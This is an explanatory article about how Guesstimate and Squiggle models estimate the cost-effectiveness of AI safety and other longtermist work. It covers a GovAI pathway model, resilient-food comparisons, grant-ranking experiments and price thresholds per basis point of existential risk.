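# Squiggle and Guesstimate models of AI risk and longtermist cost-effectiveness

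## How a Squiggle or Guesstimate model of AI risk works

Guesstimate and Squiggle are free, open-source tools for calculating with uncertain numbers. Guesstimate is a web spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges instead of single values, and Squiggle is a small programming language. Members of the effective altruism movement, who use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, have applied both tools to AI safety. Their models estimate how much an organisation, a grant or one researcher's career lowers the chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

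Ozzie Gooen announced the public beta of Guesstimate on 30 December 2015 in *Guesstimate* (Gooen, 2015), about four months after quitting a job to build it. The existing options were mostly expensive Excel plugins and statistical packages that took a long time to learn. Within seven hours of the announcement, a reader had posted a Guesstimate model of how much one additional AI safety researcher would reduce the risk of extinction. In 2019 Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit. It stayed tiny, and *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (Gooen, 2026) names only two other full-time employees, the researcher Nuño Sempere and the engineer Slava Matyuhin. QURI opened Squiggle to the public in 2022, describing it in *Squiggle early access* (2022) as "Guesstimate as a programming language". Guesstimate was easier for people who do not program, but it could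 break down on large models. Squiggle models are written as plain text, which makes them easier to extend, compare with earlier versions and audit. Both tools stayed online after QURI stopped developing new ones in 2026.

### Why longtermist funders estimate what others measure

A donor choosing among malaria charities can start from experiments. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, bases its analysis of insecticide-treated nets mainly on a meta-analysis of 23 randomised controlled trials. Longtermist funders, who give great weight to people not yet born, have no comparable evidence. They can't run a trial of AI governance research across many worlds, and if no catastrophe happens, they can't tell which grant, if any, prevented it. Sempere (2022), in *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions*, concedes that nobody can observe a reduction in existential risk. People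 can instead forecast the risk before and after a project and take the difference.

Large funders have accepted this for years. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, contrasts two kinds of giving in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Well-studied health programmes give a funder quick feedback to learn from and adjust to. Grants to reduce global catastrophic risks are unlikely to succeed, but Berger thinks their possible payoff can more than make up for the missing feedback. This doesn't tell a funder how to choose between two such grants. In Sempere's account, people relied on status, networks and expert opinion, and no one knew how much good the last longtermist dollar was doing. Sempere concedes that expected-value calculations may be poor, but they only have to beat the intuitions that funders would otherwise use. A model can't show by itself that using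 it leads to better decisions.

### Calculating with ranges

The basic input in both tools is a range. Typing "1 to 10" means being 90% confident that the true value lies between 1 and 10, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. Guesstimate's *Input Types* lists three shapes for a range, which are normal, uniform (where the ends are hard limits) and lognormal. In Squiggle, the word "to" produces a lognormal distribution, according to Squiggle's function reference. A lognormal is a skewed distribution of positive numbers whose logarithms are normally distributed. It suits multiplication and quantities known only to within some factor. Wolfram's reference page traces the distribution to Francis Galton, who observed in the 1870s that the product of many independent positive quantities tends towards this shape.

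The two ends of the range, a and b, fix the whole distribution. Write m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. The middle 90% of a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the centre, or 3.29 in all, so:

- m = (ln a + ln b) / 2
- s = (ln b − ln a) / 3.29
- median = exp(m), which equals √(ab)
- mean = exp(m + s²/2)

For "1 to 10" the median is 3.2 and the mean is 4.0. The mean is higher because a few very large values pull it up, and no values can fall below zero to offset them. The gap grows quickly as the range widens. If the estimator becomes less confident and widens the range to "0.1 to 100", the median stays at 3.2 but the mean rises to about 29. Funders who maximise expected value care about the mean, so in a model of this kind, greater uncertainty can make a project look seven times better.

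Both tools combine uncertain inputs using Monte Carlo simulation. The program draws one random value from each input, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times; the collected answers form the output distribution. FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016), written when Guesstimate was new, warns against multiplying all the best cases together and then all the worst. This gives far too wide a range because several inputs rarely reach their extremes at once. At launch, Guesstimate made around 5,000 draws per calculation. Squiggle's online editor started at 1,000, which its makers thought was enough for experimenting but too few for final results.

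Drawing each input separately assumes that the inputs are independent, but often a high value for one makes a high value for another more likely. PetroWiki, a reference work for petroleum engineers, who have long used the same technique, says that every draw should be a case an expert would agree is possible, and recommends setting correlations between inputs that move together. A modeller who types two separate ranges has not set a correlation. If two inputs are lognormal and their logarithms have correlation r, the mean of their product is exp(r × s₁ × s₂) times what it would be if they were independent, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the logarithms, and this factor is large when the ranges are wide.

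The arithmetic and simulation work out the consequences of the estimator's beliefs but add no evidence. Squiggle's *Overview* describes the language as a tool for intuitive estimates rather than data analysis. Squiggle cannot do Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising an estimate in light of observations.

### A worked example: GovAI

The outputs of AI risk models are usually in very small units. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points of existential risk. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point.

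A short model in Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) shows the whole procedure. The work is mainly about an exercise in which six researchers compared grants with one another. As an alternative, Sempere wrote a pathway model, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps by which a project could reduce risk. The project was GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance that was at the University of Oxford when Open Philanthropy made its 2018 grant. In the imagined pathway, a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, and people whom GovAI has trained or influenced are in a position to make the outcome safer.

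The first version uses single numbers. Sempere put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 12%. If it came by then, he gave a 30% chance that someone would build it in Britain, and if so, a 90% chance that the builder would be DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. In that case, he estimated, GovAI's efforts would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so they can be multiplied.

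The second version replaces the numbers with Squiggle ranges, one to a line:

- AGI before 2030: `0.01 to 0.3`
- built in Britain, if so: `0.1 to 0.5`
- built by DeepMind, if so: `0.8 to 1`
- increase in the chance of survival: `0.001 to 0.1`

A lognormal has no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so Sempere first defined a function that cuts each distribution off at 0 and 1. He acknowledges in a code comment that beta distributions, which always stay between 0 and 1, would have been the proper choice. In another comment, he says he changed his mind about the last input while turning it into a range. The final lines multiply the four distributions and convert the result to percentage points.

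Readers can redo both calculations from the inputs in the table below. The point values and ranges are Sempere's. The medians, means and final results come from a recalculation that uses the formulas above and allows for the cut-off at 1.

| Step | Point value | Range | Median of range | Mean of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| In Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 22% | 25% |
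| By DeepMind | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Gain in chance of a good outcome | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 1.0 point | 2.6 points |
| Reduction in existential risk | 16.2 basis points | about 0.06 to 20 basis points | 1.1 basis points | 5.2 basis points |

Neither result matches the post. For the point version, Sempere reports 8.1 basis points, exactly half of 16.2. Most likely, Sempere also multiplied by the "initial 50% chance" of a good outcome. That 50% is the baseline for GovAI's improvement, so the five-point gain already takes it into account. For the ranges, Sempere reports 0.52%, or 52 basis points, but the inputs give 0.052%. This looks like a misplaced decimal point. A few paragraphs later, Sempere gives the figure as 0.72% without explaining the change.

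Random sampling cannot explain a factor of ten. About half of the mean comes from the top 5% of draws, so a short simulation is noisy, but with 1,000 draws the typical error would still be only about 12%. That noise might explain part of the difference between 0.52 and 0.72.

Correcting the errors reverses one of the post's findings. Sempere writes that moving from point values to ranges raised the estimate about sixfold. In the recalculated figures, the change lowered the estimate to a third of its previous value, mainly because the average gain from GovAI's work fell from 5 percentage points to 2.6. Sempere's practical conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity is more robust. The post values each basis point of risk reduction at $100 million to $1 billion, so the corrected reduction would still be worth roughly $0.5 billion to $5 billion, far more than the centre's budget.

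Readers can see these errors because the post published its inputs. Had it given only "52 basis points", they would have had no way to doubt the figure, especially since Sempere says that estimates of this kind can be expected to vary by about an order of magnitude, so a tenfold mistake would be hard to notice. But publishing the steps does not guarantee that anyone checks them. No commenter on the post corrected the GovAI figures, although one did catch an impossible interval elsewhere in it, a range of 250 to 320 around a median of 35. Sempere's own site still has the three original numbers.

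Simulation also avoids the overly wide range that comes from combining all the best or worst cases. Multiplying the four lower ends gives 0.008 basis points and multiplying the four upper ends gives 150, a ratio of nearly 19,000 to 1. The simulated 90% interval runs from about 0.06 to 20 basis points, a ratio about fifty times smaller. If the inputs are independent, all four fall below their lower ends only about once in 150,000 draws. They can never all exceed their upper ends, because the DeepMind input is capped at 1, the upper end of its range.

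That independence is doubtful here, because the date of AGI and GovAI's influence on the outcome may well be linked. If AGI comes soon, governance researchers will have had less time to train people and place them. A correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of those two inputs would roughly halve the mean. One could also argue for the opposite sign, because GovAI's current contacts would still be in their jobs if AGI came soon. A correlation of +0.5 would roughly double the mean. The code includes neither correlation, and the choice between them matters about as much as the arithmetic error in the point version.

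Most of the uncertainty comes from GovAI's effect, whose range spans a factor of 100, compared with 30 for the date of AGI, 5 for Britain and 1.25 for DeepMind. On a logarithmic scale, GovAI's effect supplies about 60% of the variance in the result and the date of AGI about a third, so better information about DeepMind's position within Britain would reduce the uncertainty by almost nothing. GovAI's effect is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Sempere calls the five-point improvement the key number and explains that it rests mostly on one sign of influence, which is that GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere calls this method very crude and could imagine a better estimate anywhere from under 0.5% to over 5%. With the other point values unchanged, 0.5% and 5% give 1.6 and 16 basis points.

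Commenters on the post criticized this part of the model. One found the estimate too optimistic and trusted it less than most rough calculations, because GovAI's main contribution was probably building the field of AI governance, which the model leaves out. This objection is reasonable whether including field-building would raise or lower the estimate. Under the model's four steps, GovAI has no effect if AGI arrives after 2030 or in California, but people trained at GovAI could matter in either case. Sempere replied that the rough figure was still meaningful.

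Another commenter questioned whether to use ranges at all. The last input is a distribution over a change in probability, and it is hard to know which uncertainties it should include. If a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless, the estimator could multiply the whole range by 0.2 or spread it out so that most of it lies near zero. Sempere answered that the choice depends on the estimator's purpose. Both methods can give the same mean, so a funder who looks only at expected value can use either. The median and the 90% interval will differ, however, and a reader who sees only "0.001 to 0.1" cannot tell which uncertainties the estimator has included.

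## Comparing AI safety organisations and grants

A funder who knows that GovAI might reduce existential risk by five basis points still has to compare it with other projects. David Denkenberger of the University of Alaska Fairbanks attempted a comparison of this kind. In 2017 he built a Guesstimate model that compared research on AGI safety with preparing to feed people after a nuclear war. He had also co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works on that preparation, so he had a stake in the result.

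### Resilient foods and AGI safety

Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for five to ten years after a full-scale nuclear war, and the world stores only about half a year of food. Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce in those conditions, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria that digest natural gas. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared planning and research on these foods with further spending on AGI safety, assuming that AGI safety would already have received $3 billion. They first built their models in Guesstimate, then rebuilt them in Analytica, a modelling program with better tools for sensitivity analysis, and ran 32,000 samples. The two programs gave the same results apart from sampling noise.

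Both sides of the comparison measure the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar saves. On the food side, this is:

value per dollar = yearly chance of catastrophe × share of potential lost × share of that loss prevented × years the preparation stays useful ÷ cost

The modellers used two sets of inputs to add up the results for nuclear war and for smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10%. Denkenberger supplied one set, based partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. His co-author Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the other.

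| Input (mean) | Survey model | Sandberg model |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, chance per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Potential lost in a nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| 10% food shock, chance per year | 3% | 0.9% |
| Potential lost in a food shock | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 30% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

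For the AGI side, Denkenberger and his co-authors adapted an Oxford Prioritisation Project model of donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. That model drew on earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. It was unpublished, but they used it because they knew of no other credible public model. It starts with a mean chance of about 5% that AGI destroys humanity's potential. It then assumes that the field has about 500 researchers and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. With diminishing returns, the first extra researcher does about 1.4 times as much as the average one, and also draws others into the field, for a total of 2.3 extra researchers. Multiplying these means gives about ten microdooms per researcher, at a career cost of $6 million.

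Denkenberger and colleagues had already used the same method in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021). The paper covers disasters such as extreme solar storms and coordinated cyberattacks. The preparations, which include a shortwave radio network and tested instructions for farming without machines, would cost $30 million to $50 million. The paper again has two models, one using Sandberg's inputs and one drawing on a poll of the audience at an effective altruism conference. Half of those polled put the loss of potential from a global industrial collapse between 10% and 100%, which the modellers entered as 30%.

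In the table below, a ratio above 1 favours the disaster preparation, and "confidence" is the share of draws in which it beats AGI safety. The "last dollar" is the final dollar of the planned programme, which is the 100 millionth for foods.

| Model | Last dollar: ratio of means | Last dollar: confidence | Next dollar: ratio of means | Next dollar: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foods, survey | 6 | 84% | 400 | 98% |
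| Foods, Sandberg | 4 | 93% | 100 | 99% |
| Loss of industry, poll | 20 | 88% | 5,000 | over 99% |
| Loss of industry, Sandberg | 0.05 | 50% | 20 | 99% |

The bottom row shows how far the two measures can diverge. With Sandberg's inputs, the last dollar spent on industrial preparation has about a 50% chance of beating one spent on AGI safety, yet AGI safety is 20 times better on average because its range is wider and includes some enormous successes. A funder who maximises expected value would choose AGI safety, while one who wanted to pick the better option most often would be indifferent.

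Much of the difference in value between the last dollar and the next comes from the modellers' assumption of logarithmic returns, under which a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Donors had spent less than $1 million on resilient foods, so the next dollar is worth roughly 80 times as much as the 80 millionth, whatever the inputs about war and famine.

The ratios also look unreliable. Multiplying the mean inputs of the survey model gives a ratio above 200 for the average food dollar, but Denkenberger and colleagues report 20. For the ratio to be that low, the simulated mean for AGI safety would have to lie above the 95th percentile of its distribution, which can happen if a few extreme draws dominate the mean. These draws may come from the number of safety researchers. The model divides by this number and draws it from a normal distribution whose lower tail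 reaches zero, so a draw of only one or two researchers makes each of them extremely valuable. If this is the cause, the published ratios understate the cost-effectiveness of foods relative to AGI safety. The modellers trust the confidence figures more than the ratios.

### What would reverse the result

Denkenberger and colleagues tested their result by moving inputs to the pessimistic ends of their 90% intervals until AGI safety became more cost-effective than foods. For the next dollar spent on foods, this took three changes in the survey model: a lower chance of nuclear war, less long-term damage from a 10% food shock, and less benefit from preparation in a nuclear war. In Sandberg's model, it took those three plus a higher cost and a shorter useful life. In the loss-of-industry paper, it took seven changes in the poll model and four in Sandberg's. The modellers didn't vary the AGI inputs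 in either test.

They also ran these tests only for the next dollar, where the lead is largest. At the 100 millionth dollar, the survey model's ratio is 6. If preparation prevented only 3% of the loss from nuclear war and 2% of the loss from food shocks, the low ends of their ranges, instead of 30% of each, that alone would reverse the result. In Sandberg's model, a shorter useful life alone might erase the lead. The modellers acknowledge that preparation would lose its purpose once AGI had either destroyed humanity or given it better ways to survive. If AGI arrived in 20 years, the 75-year useful life would shrink to about a quarter, and the fourfold lead would disappear.

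The two halves of the survey model also contradict each other. With mean inputs, the food half implies that nuclear war and food shocks would destroy about 12% of humanity's expected potential in 20 years. The AGI half puts total existential risk at 16% over a century and attributes about a quarter of that to AGI, which leaves about 12% for all other risks over a period five times as long. Some of the lost potential in the food half may come from setbacks too mild to count as existential, but these would have to account for most of it to reconcile the two figures. Sandberg's much lower damage estimates avoid this contradiction, so his version gives the better argument for resilient foods.

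The comparison also depends on which routes to long-term harm the model includes. The original 2017 version counted only the chance that civilisation would collapse and never recover, and it estimated that the 100 millionth dollar spent on alternative foods did about half as much good as a dollar spent on AGI safety. Denkenberger later added other routes, such as worse values after a catastrophe, and alternative foods then came out ahead of AGI safety.

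### The Unjournal's evaluations

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, chose the resilient foods paper for its first evaluation. *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* (Reinstein, 2023) introduced the three reviewers as Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst; Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement; and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist. Their evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2023) gave the paper overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Janzwood, who gave the 65, disclosed a friendship with Sandberg and declined to judge the modelling.

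Bates made the harshest and most specific criticisms. Only eight of the 32 researchers who were sent the survey replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and Denkenberger and colleagues say that four were affiliated with ALLFED. Bates suggested running the model without them. Bates also saw Sandberg's version as a survey with one respondent, so agreement between the two models added little. The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey model's parameters. That answers the suspicion of copying, but Sandberg's model still relies on one person's estimates.

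Bates also objected to using AGI safety as the yardstick. A mediocre case for foods can look excellent beside a poor case for AGI safety, and even a harmful food programme could win if the alternative were worse. Bates wanted both compared with doing nothing. The authors replied that they would have used Open Philanthropy's last longtermist dollar as the benchmark if an estimate had been available, and that their median result was about 10,000 times better than the estimate that had since appeared. An advantage that large over a major professional funder is at least as likely to come from a wrong input as from a neglected opportunity.

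The most damaging exchange was about cost. Bates thought it "prima facie absurd" that spending about $86 million could prevent about 40% of the harm of a nuclear war between great powers. The budget seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge, and the model seemed to assume that supply chains would survive. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They did not publish a new result with the higher cost, though the lead for the last dollar spent was only four- to sixfold.

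Bates questioned the assumption of logarithmic returns, suggesting that inventing a food might be all or nothing, in which case the first dollars buy no protection. The authors answered that early research is cheap and raises the odds of success. This is plausible for a first literature review, but it doesn't establish the curve that makes the next dollar 80 times better than the last. Hanea asked how they had chosen the model's structure, since they had tested only its inputs, and whether the risks of nuclear war and AGI were independent. The authors replied that the two surely interact, but that modelling the interaction was beyond the paper's scope.

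Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods based on this paper. The authors said they had never meant to suggest doing so. They had picked AGI safety because many people regard AGI as the largest existential risk, and they wanted more funding for both causes.

### Sempere's evaluations of organisations

Sempere had challenged an earlier version of the ALLFED model before the journal published the paper. His *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) reviewed a dozen groups to see whether numerical evaluation could work for longtermist charities. At the time, ALLFED's Guesstimate model gave 95% confidence that the next dollar spent on foods would be more cost-effective than one spent on AI safety, and 60% confidence for the 100 millionth dollar. Sempere replaced the inputs he disagreed with, chiefly the chance of cost overruns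 and the benefit of ALLFED's work in a disaster, and got 50% and 15%. He agreed with the 50% but thought the 15% was too low.

The same spreadsheet gave a probability of about 95% with its maker's estimates and about 50% with those of Sempere, a sympathetic reader. Sempere called the 95% untrustworthy, but he thought 50% was still a good result and the case for some organisation in this area was fairly solid. He still doubted whether ALLFED could do the work well, which the model doesn't address. Some colleagues had told him that it was not especially competent, and ALLFED had not answered his questions about its budget and staff. The published survey model gave higher probabilities, at 98% and 84%, than the one he had disputed.

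For each organisation, Sempere listed the questions someone would have to answer to quantify its impact. Some were about the problem it works on, such as the chance of a catastrophe in which ALLFED's work would matter. Others were about the quality of its research, its influence on policy, and whether it could grow without getting worse. He left out most of the organisations that an annual review of AI alignment charities already covered, which excluded many technical AI safety groups.

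Sempere found the groups working on AI hard to assess. He read the testimony that staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, had given to Congress. He found it careful and lucid but could not tell whether it had changed any policy. He relied instead on Open Philanthropy's decision to give CSET $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in 2021. A funder can't check its own judgement with an evaluation that rests on its own grants. He thought GovAI's work particularly valuable and praised how clearly it explained its route to impact. The Future of Life Institute had drawn attention to autonomous weapons without getting a ban, and he wasn't sure what its policy work was worth. He said he was confused about the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems and the risk of astronomical suffering.

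Sempere attempted something like a calculation of output only for LessWrong, a forum where much AI alignment research appears. He guessed that a post with 100 votes represented two weeks of a researcher's time. At that rate, the roughly 40,000 votes cast on posts in 2020 would equal about 17 years of research, produced with the help of a team of six. The estimate is weakest on counterfactual value because, as Sempere noted, many of the posts might have appeared elsewhere without LessWrong. Employees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written about a quarter of the most popular posts.

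Sempere had expected to produce estimates like GiveWell's but many orders of magnitude more uncertain, which would still have been useful. He imagined one organisation that produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of value for a given amount of resources, and another that produces between 0.01 and 1,000. The ranges overlap heavily, but if both are lognormal and independent, the first organisation is better in about 85% of draws. He stopped short of making such estimates because he would have had to put numbers on all the open questions and then convert testimony, forum posts and famine plans into a common unit. He considered "quality-adjusted research projects", but a good project in one field may matter far more than one in another. He also considered the "microtopia", a millionth of the value of an ideal future, which has the right scope, but nobody knows how to measure it.

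### Six researchers and nine grants

With relative values, the estimator doesn't need an absolute unit and only has to say how many times more valuable one item is than another. This can also remove some of the uncertainty. If two grants are worth X × a and X × b, where X is the importance of AI safety as a whole, X cancels and the ratio is a/b, so people who disagree strongly about X can still agree on which grant was better. The comparison between foods and AGI safety has no such cancellation, because the two halves of that model share no uncertain inputs.

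Sempere's 2022 experiment, which is also the source of the GovAI pathway model, tried this method on nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. Six researchers each valued the grants in two ways. In the first, they compared pairs of grants, stating how many times better one was than the other. Linking these comparisons gives the value of every grant relative to a reference. If A is ten times as good as B, and B is five times as good as C, then A should be 50 times as good as C. Someone who directly compares A with C and answers "20" has been inconsistent, and software can find a compromise between the answers.

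The second method was a hierarchical tree, in which the researcher grouped grants that were easy to compare, valued them within each branch, and then linked the branches. This requires fewer comparisons between very different things, such as a fellowship and a policy seminar, but an error in one link shifts the estimated value of every grant on that branch.

The two methods should have given each person roughly the same values, but they often produced 90% intervals for the same grant that did not overlap. When two intervals don't overlap, at least one of them misses the true value. Well-calibrated 90% intervals miss one time in ten, so two of them should fail to overlap at most a fifth of the time on average. More frequent failures mean that the researchers were overconfident, whatever the grants were worth.

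The group then discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again, and their estimates moved closer together. This convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, especially since the researchers' own two methods had just disagreed. Some of it may have been real learning, since a person who knows what a grantee did with the money can correct five people who don't. But people also converge when they defer to whoever sounds most confident or settle on the first number they hear. Discussion can also shrink the researchers' individual errors without reducing the error they all share, perhaps from relying on the same reputations. The narrower spread then makes the group look more accurate than it is. Better checks would be estimates from a second group that had never met the first, or forecasts of something observable, such as how an independent expert would rate the grants after a week of study.

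Many of the researchers assigned most of the total value to a single grant. This might reflect insight into that grant, but wide ranges also produce this pattern by themselves. If the values of nine grants follow a lognormal distribution whose middle 90% spans a factor of about 700, the best grant will typically hold around 60% of the total. Anyone who believes that grants differ by orders of magnitude will therefore end up with one dominant grant, even if they choose the wrong one. For the funder, the estimated value of the whole portfolio then depends on a single judgement, and more careful work on the other eight grants would hardly change it.

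With all six researchers present, the hour of discussion took six person-hours, or 40 minutes per grant. If the two rounds of estimates took each person another two hours in total, the whole exercise would have taken two person-hours per grant. For a foundation that makes grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars, that is little time to spend finding out where people disagree. For important decisions, Sempere recommended slower methods, such as modelling each grant's pathway to impact.

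## What a reduction in risk costs and what a career is worth

A funder who has compared grants with one another still needs a maximum price per basis point of risk reduction to decide whether even the best grant is worth its cost. SoGive, a British charity evaluator, commissioned Sempere to estimate one. Years later, in July 2026, he posted the work to the Effective Altruism Forum as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Sempere, 2026). He wrote there that he had since lost the "youthful innocence" to think such an exercise worth the effort.

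### Three meanings of a price

Sempere suspects that people have overvalued longtermist projects because a dollar figure for risk reduction can mean three different things. One is how much good it would do to save the world. This is the number of people who would live times the value of their lives, at perhaps $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A basis point of extinction risk corresponds to 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, so if each had 40 years left, removing that risk would be worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion.

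Lowering extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves an expected 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people. Global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so saving that many lives through them would cost about $4 billion. If a basis point costs less than that, reducing risk is the better buy, even for a donor who cares only about people alive today.

A donor who has already decided to reduce existential risk needs to know the lowest cost of reducing it by one basis point. Sempere compares this with buying headphones. He once estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him in mental health and productivity, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so he had no reason to pay $6,000.

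### Deriving the thresholds

Sempere's most ambitious threshold assumes that spending all the money available for reducing existential risk would be a good outcome if it brought the risk to zero. He put the money at $3 billion to $15 billion, based mainly on Open Philanthropy's roughly $10 billion, and the risk over about a century at 7% to 30%. Middle values of $6.7 billion and 16%, or 1,600 basis points, give the model's median of $4.2 million per basis point. The mean is $5.4 million, and the range is $1.5 million to $13.2 million. Sempere thinks funders should be eager to support anything cheaper. But the threshold is just the available money divided by the risk, so it isn't evidence that such projects exist.

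Sempere bases his ceiling on the price of a basis point on the largest effort he thought humanity could make, a "mega Manhattan project" employing 10 million to 100 million people at $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years. The middle values multiply to about $32 trillion. If spending that much reduced the risk from 100% to zero, each of the 10,000 basis points would cost about $3.2 billion. Sempere would reject any project above this price. He concedes that a limit on what civilisation could pay doesn't logically apply to a small donor, but he treats a higher price as a strong sign of inefficiency.

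Between these two he placed a benchmark, technical AI safety research of the kind that trainees do at MATS, a mentoring programme. If a project reduces risk less per dollar than this, the donor can fund safety research instead. The calculation is:

cost per basis point = people in the field × yearly cost of each × years worked so far ÷ basis points of risk reduced

Sempere assumed 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year over 3 to 7 years, and a reduction in risk of 0.01% to 2%. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. About two-thirds of the uncertainty, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the reduction in risk, for which he had only intuition. He felt sure that it was below 5% and took 2% as a reasonable upper end. SoGive suspected that the reduction might be larger and the field smaller and younger, which would all lower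 the cost per basis point. It also suspected that each person might cost more, which would raise it.

The model files end in .c, so Sempere wrote them in C rather than Squiggle. He probably used *squiggle.c* (Sempere, 2023), his own small library for Monte Carlo estimation. In its documentation, he calls it an alternative that addresses his frustrations with Squiggle and says he uses it for consulting projects.

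### Mean and median cost

Of Sempere's two best-known figures, the $5.4 million threshold is a mean and the $3 billion ceiling is a median. He also reports how many basis points $1 million buys on average, and the last column below is the inverse of that average.

| Threshold, per basis point | Median cost | Mean cost | Cost from mean reduction per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | $3.5 million |
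| Technical AI safety | $27 million | $94 billion | $7.4 million |
| Ceiling | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | $1.5 billion |

For technical AI safety, the estimated cost of reducing risk varies by a factor of more than 10,000 depending on which statistic is used. Suppose there is an even chance that $1 million buys one basis point of risk reduction and an even chance that it buys a ten-thousandth of one. On average, $1 million then buys half a basis point, or $2 million per basis point. But a basis point costs $1 million in the first case and $10 billion in the second, so the mean cost per basis point is about $5 billion.

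No donor with $1 million will keep paying until risk falls by a whole basis point, so the $5 billion figure is irrelevant to the decision. Donors who maximise expected risk reduction need to know how much reduction their money buys on average, which in Sempere's model works out to $7.4 million per basis point. The true cost is equally likely to be above or below the $27 million median. The median is a fair description of the uncertainty, but it gives no extra weight to the cases in which safety research works extremely well.

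The $94 billion mean is unstable, and another run would give a different figure. The standard deviation is $70 trillion, or 750 times the mean. If the model used a million draws, as the library's own examples do, a single draw must have supplied more than half of the mean. The cause is probably that the input is a beta distribution, since one fitted to "0.01% to 2%" reproduces Sempere's median much better than a lognormal does. Such a distribution has so much probability near zero that dividing by it gives a cost with no finite mean.

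Measured by expected risk reduction per dollar, technical AI safety costs only about twice as much as the ambitious threshold. Its mean cost is 14 times the ceiling, so a reader who compared mean costs would refuse to fund it.

### Earlier prices

Most of the earlier prices that Sempere lists came from a 2021 forum question by a user named Linch, who asked how many dollars effective altruists should trade for a basis point of existential risk. Linch's own answer was $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. He would comfortably fund a project at $100 million if the estimate was solid, and leaned against it at $1 billion. Another user, Khorton, multiplied 700,000 lives by $5,000 each and got $3.5 billion. Sempere made the same calculation but added the people of later years, discounted at 5% a year, which multiplies the total by 20 and gave him an answer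 of over $70 billion. He also built Guesstimate versions. In a podcast interview, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point.

These answers differ by up to a factor of 700, mostly because they address different questions. Khorton, Sempere and Cotra were comparing risk reduction with global health, while Linch was estimating the cost of reducing risk by a basis point. Thomas Kwa later worked backwards from Linch's range in an unpublished set of estimates, and Sempere used it to value GovAI's work. Before commissioning Sempere's thresholds, SoGive had tentatively proposed £750 million, the median of the guesses it had collected, including Linch's. By then, Linch had called the figures off-the-cuff and warned against basing large decisions on them, fearing that people would copy one another.

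One price in Sempere's list is wrong. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built software for comparing causes, and Sempere reports that one of its default projects reduces existential risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which would beat his ambitious threshold. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, which is about 80 times his figure and falls inside Linch's range.

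### What one more researcher adds

For someone choosing a career, the question is how much one more person reduces the risk. The microdooms model, a programming notebook written mostly by the language model GPT-4, assumes that 350 people work on AI safety and that the ideal number would be 100,000. Going from nobody to the ideal number would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns. This formula fits the description:

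risk reduction = 20 points × ln(n + 1) / ln(100,001)

Raising n from 350 to 351 averts 49 microdooms, which is the published result. The formula also implies that the first 350 researchers have already cut the risk by about 10 percentage points, or about 290 microdooms each, so the average researcher in this model averts nearly six times as many as the next one would.

Another calculation in the same notebook leaves out this difference. It divides a 10-point reduction in risk among 350 people, assuming that a tenth of them account for 90% of the impact. The mean is 286 microdooms per person and the median is 31. Both figures are shares of what the field has already achieved, so they don't measure what a newcomer would add. A third version assumes that risk falls linearly by 10 points as the field grows from 350 to 10,000 people, which gives 10 microdooms per career.

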